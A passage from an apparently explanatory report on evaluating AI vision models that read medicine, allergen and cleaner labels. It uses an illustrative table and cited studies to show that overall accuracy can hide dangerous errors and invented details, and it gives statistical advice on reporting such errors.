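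| 218 | 182 | −0.3 to 6.6 points |

GPT-4.1 was probably better in the first case, but the lead in the second could be chance. An evaluator should publish b and c for each pair of models so that anyone can do this calculation.

Jayaraman replaced the parts of the phone program that read prescriptions and ran a paired comparison, testing both versions on the same photographs. The share of medicines found rose from 8% to 67%, a gain of 59 points with an interval of 40 to 78. A test with only 15 prescriptions can show that a very large improvement is real, but it leaves the size uncertain.

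### A reporting table

The table below shows how to report results for two models on the 300 products in the sampling plan, using one photograph of each product. The figures are made up for illustration. In each cell, the first number is for model A and the second for model B. "Shown" is the number of fields that the photographs show clearly or partly. "Coverage" is the share of those fields on which the model did not decline to answer. Invented details are measured on another 60 fields that the photographs don't show: 20 medicine strengths, 20 sets of allergens and 20 warnings.

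| Product class and field | Shown | Right | Wrong value | Omission | Invented detail | Coverage | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines: name | 100 | 95 / 92 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 94% | 2 / 1 |
| Medicines: strength | 80 | 70 / 62 | 9 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 11 / 2 | 100% / 80% | 8 / 1 |
| Foods with allergens: allergens | 80 | 70 / 66 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 6 / 1 | 100% / 86% | 9 / 2 |
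| Foods and toiletries: variety | 140 | 135 / 121 | 4 / 11 | 1 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 99% | 0 / 0 |
| Cleaners: warning against mixing | 40 | 34 / 33 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 100% / 85% | 5 / 1 |
| Cleaners: variety | 60 | 58 / 51 | 2 / 6 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 98% | 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | **500** | **462 / 425** | **23 / 20** | **15 / 13** | **21 / 3** | **100% / 92%** | **24 / 5** |

Model A has the higher accuracy, 92.4% against 85.0%, and would rank first on accuracy alone, but it also makes nearly five times as many dangerous errors. More than half of its lead comes from varieties of food, toiletries and cleaners, where a mistake usually has minor consequences for the user. Its most serious fault is giving strengths and allergens that the photograph doesn't show. These errors don't affect the 92.4%, which covers only visible fields.

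Model B is safer partly because it declines to answer more often. It did not give 42 facts that were legible, 16 of them medicine strengths. Someone might reasonably use model A for sorting tins and model B for tablets.

Real tests have produced similar reversals. The second food test by Hansen and colleagues used time-lapse pictures of food spoiling. ChatGPT-4 Vision and VisPercep were almost equally accurate, at 71.0% and 70.7%, but ChatGPT wrongly called food safe 14 times and VisPercep 96 times. On the prescriptions tested by Somil and colleagues, the most accurate model also produced the most fabrications in the most dangerous tier.

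An evaluator should check that a difference like 24 to 5 isn't due to chance. If all 29 dangerous errors were on different products and the models were equally prone to them, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. However, a model that mistakes one medicine for another may get both the name and the strength wrong, making two errors on one product, so the evaluator should also count the products with at least one dangerous error. Results of zero need an upper limit too, because a model that made no dangerous errors on 140 varieties could still have a true error rate of about 2%.

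Somil and colleagues withhold a model's results on hard-to-read fields if there are fewer than five such fields. That minimum is very low for a safety claim, because a model that gets all five right could still be wrong about 45% of the time. For small groups, it is better to report counts without percentages.

The allergen row uses the profile of someone with the relevant allergy. For the profile with no allergies, the totals fall to 15 dangerous errors for model A and 3 for model B.
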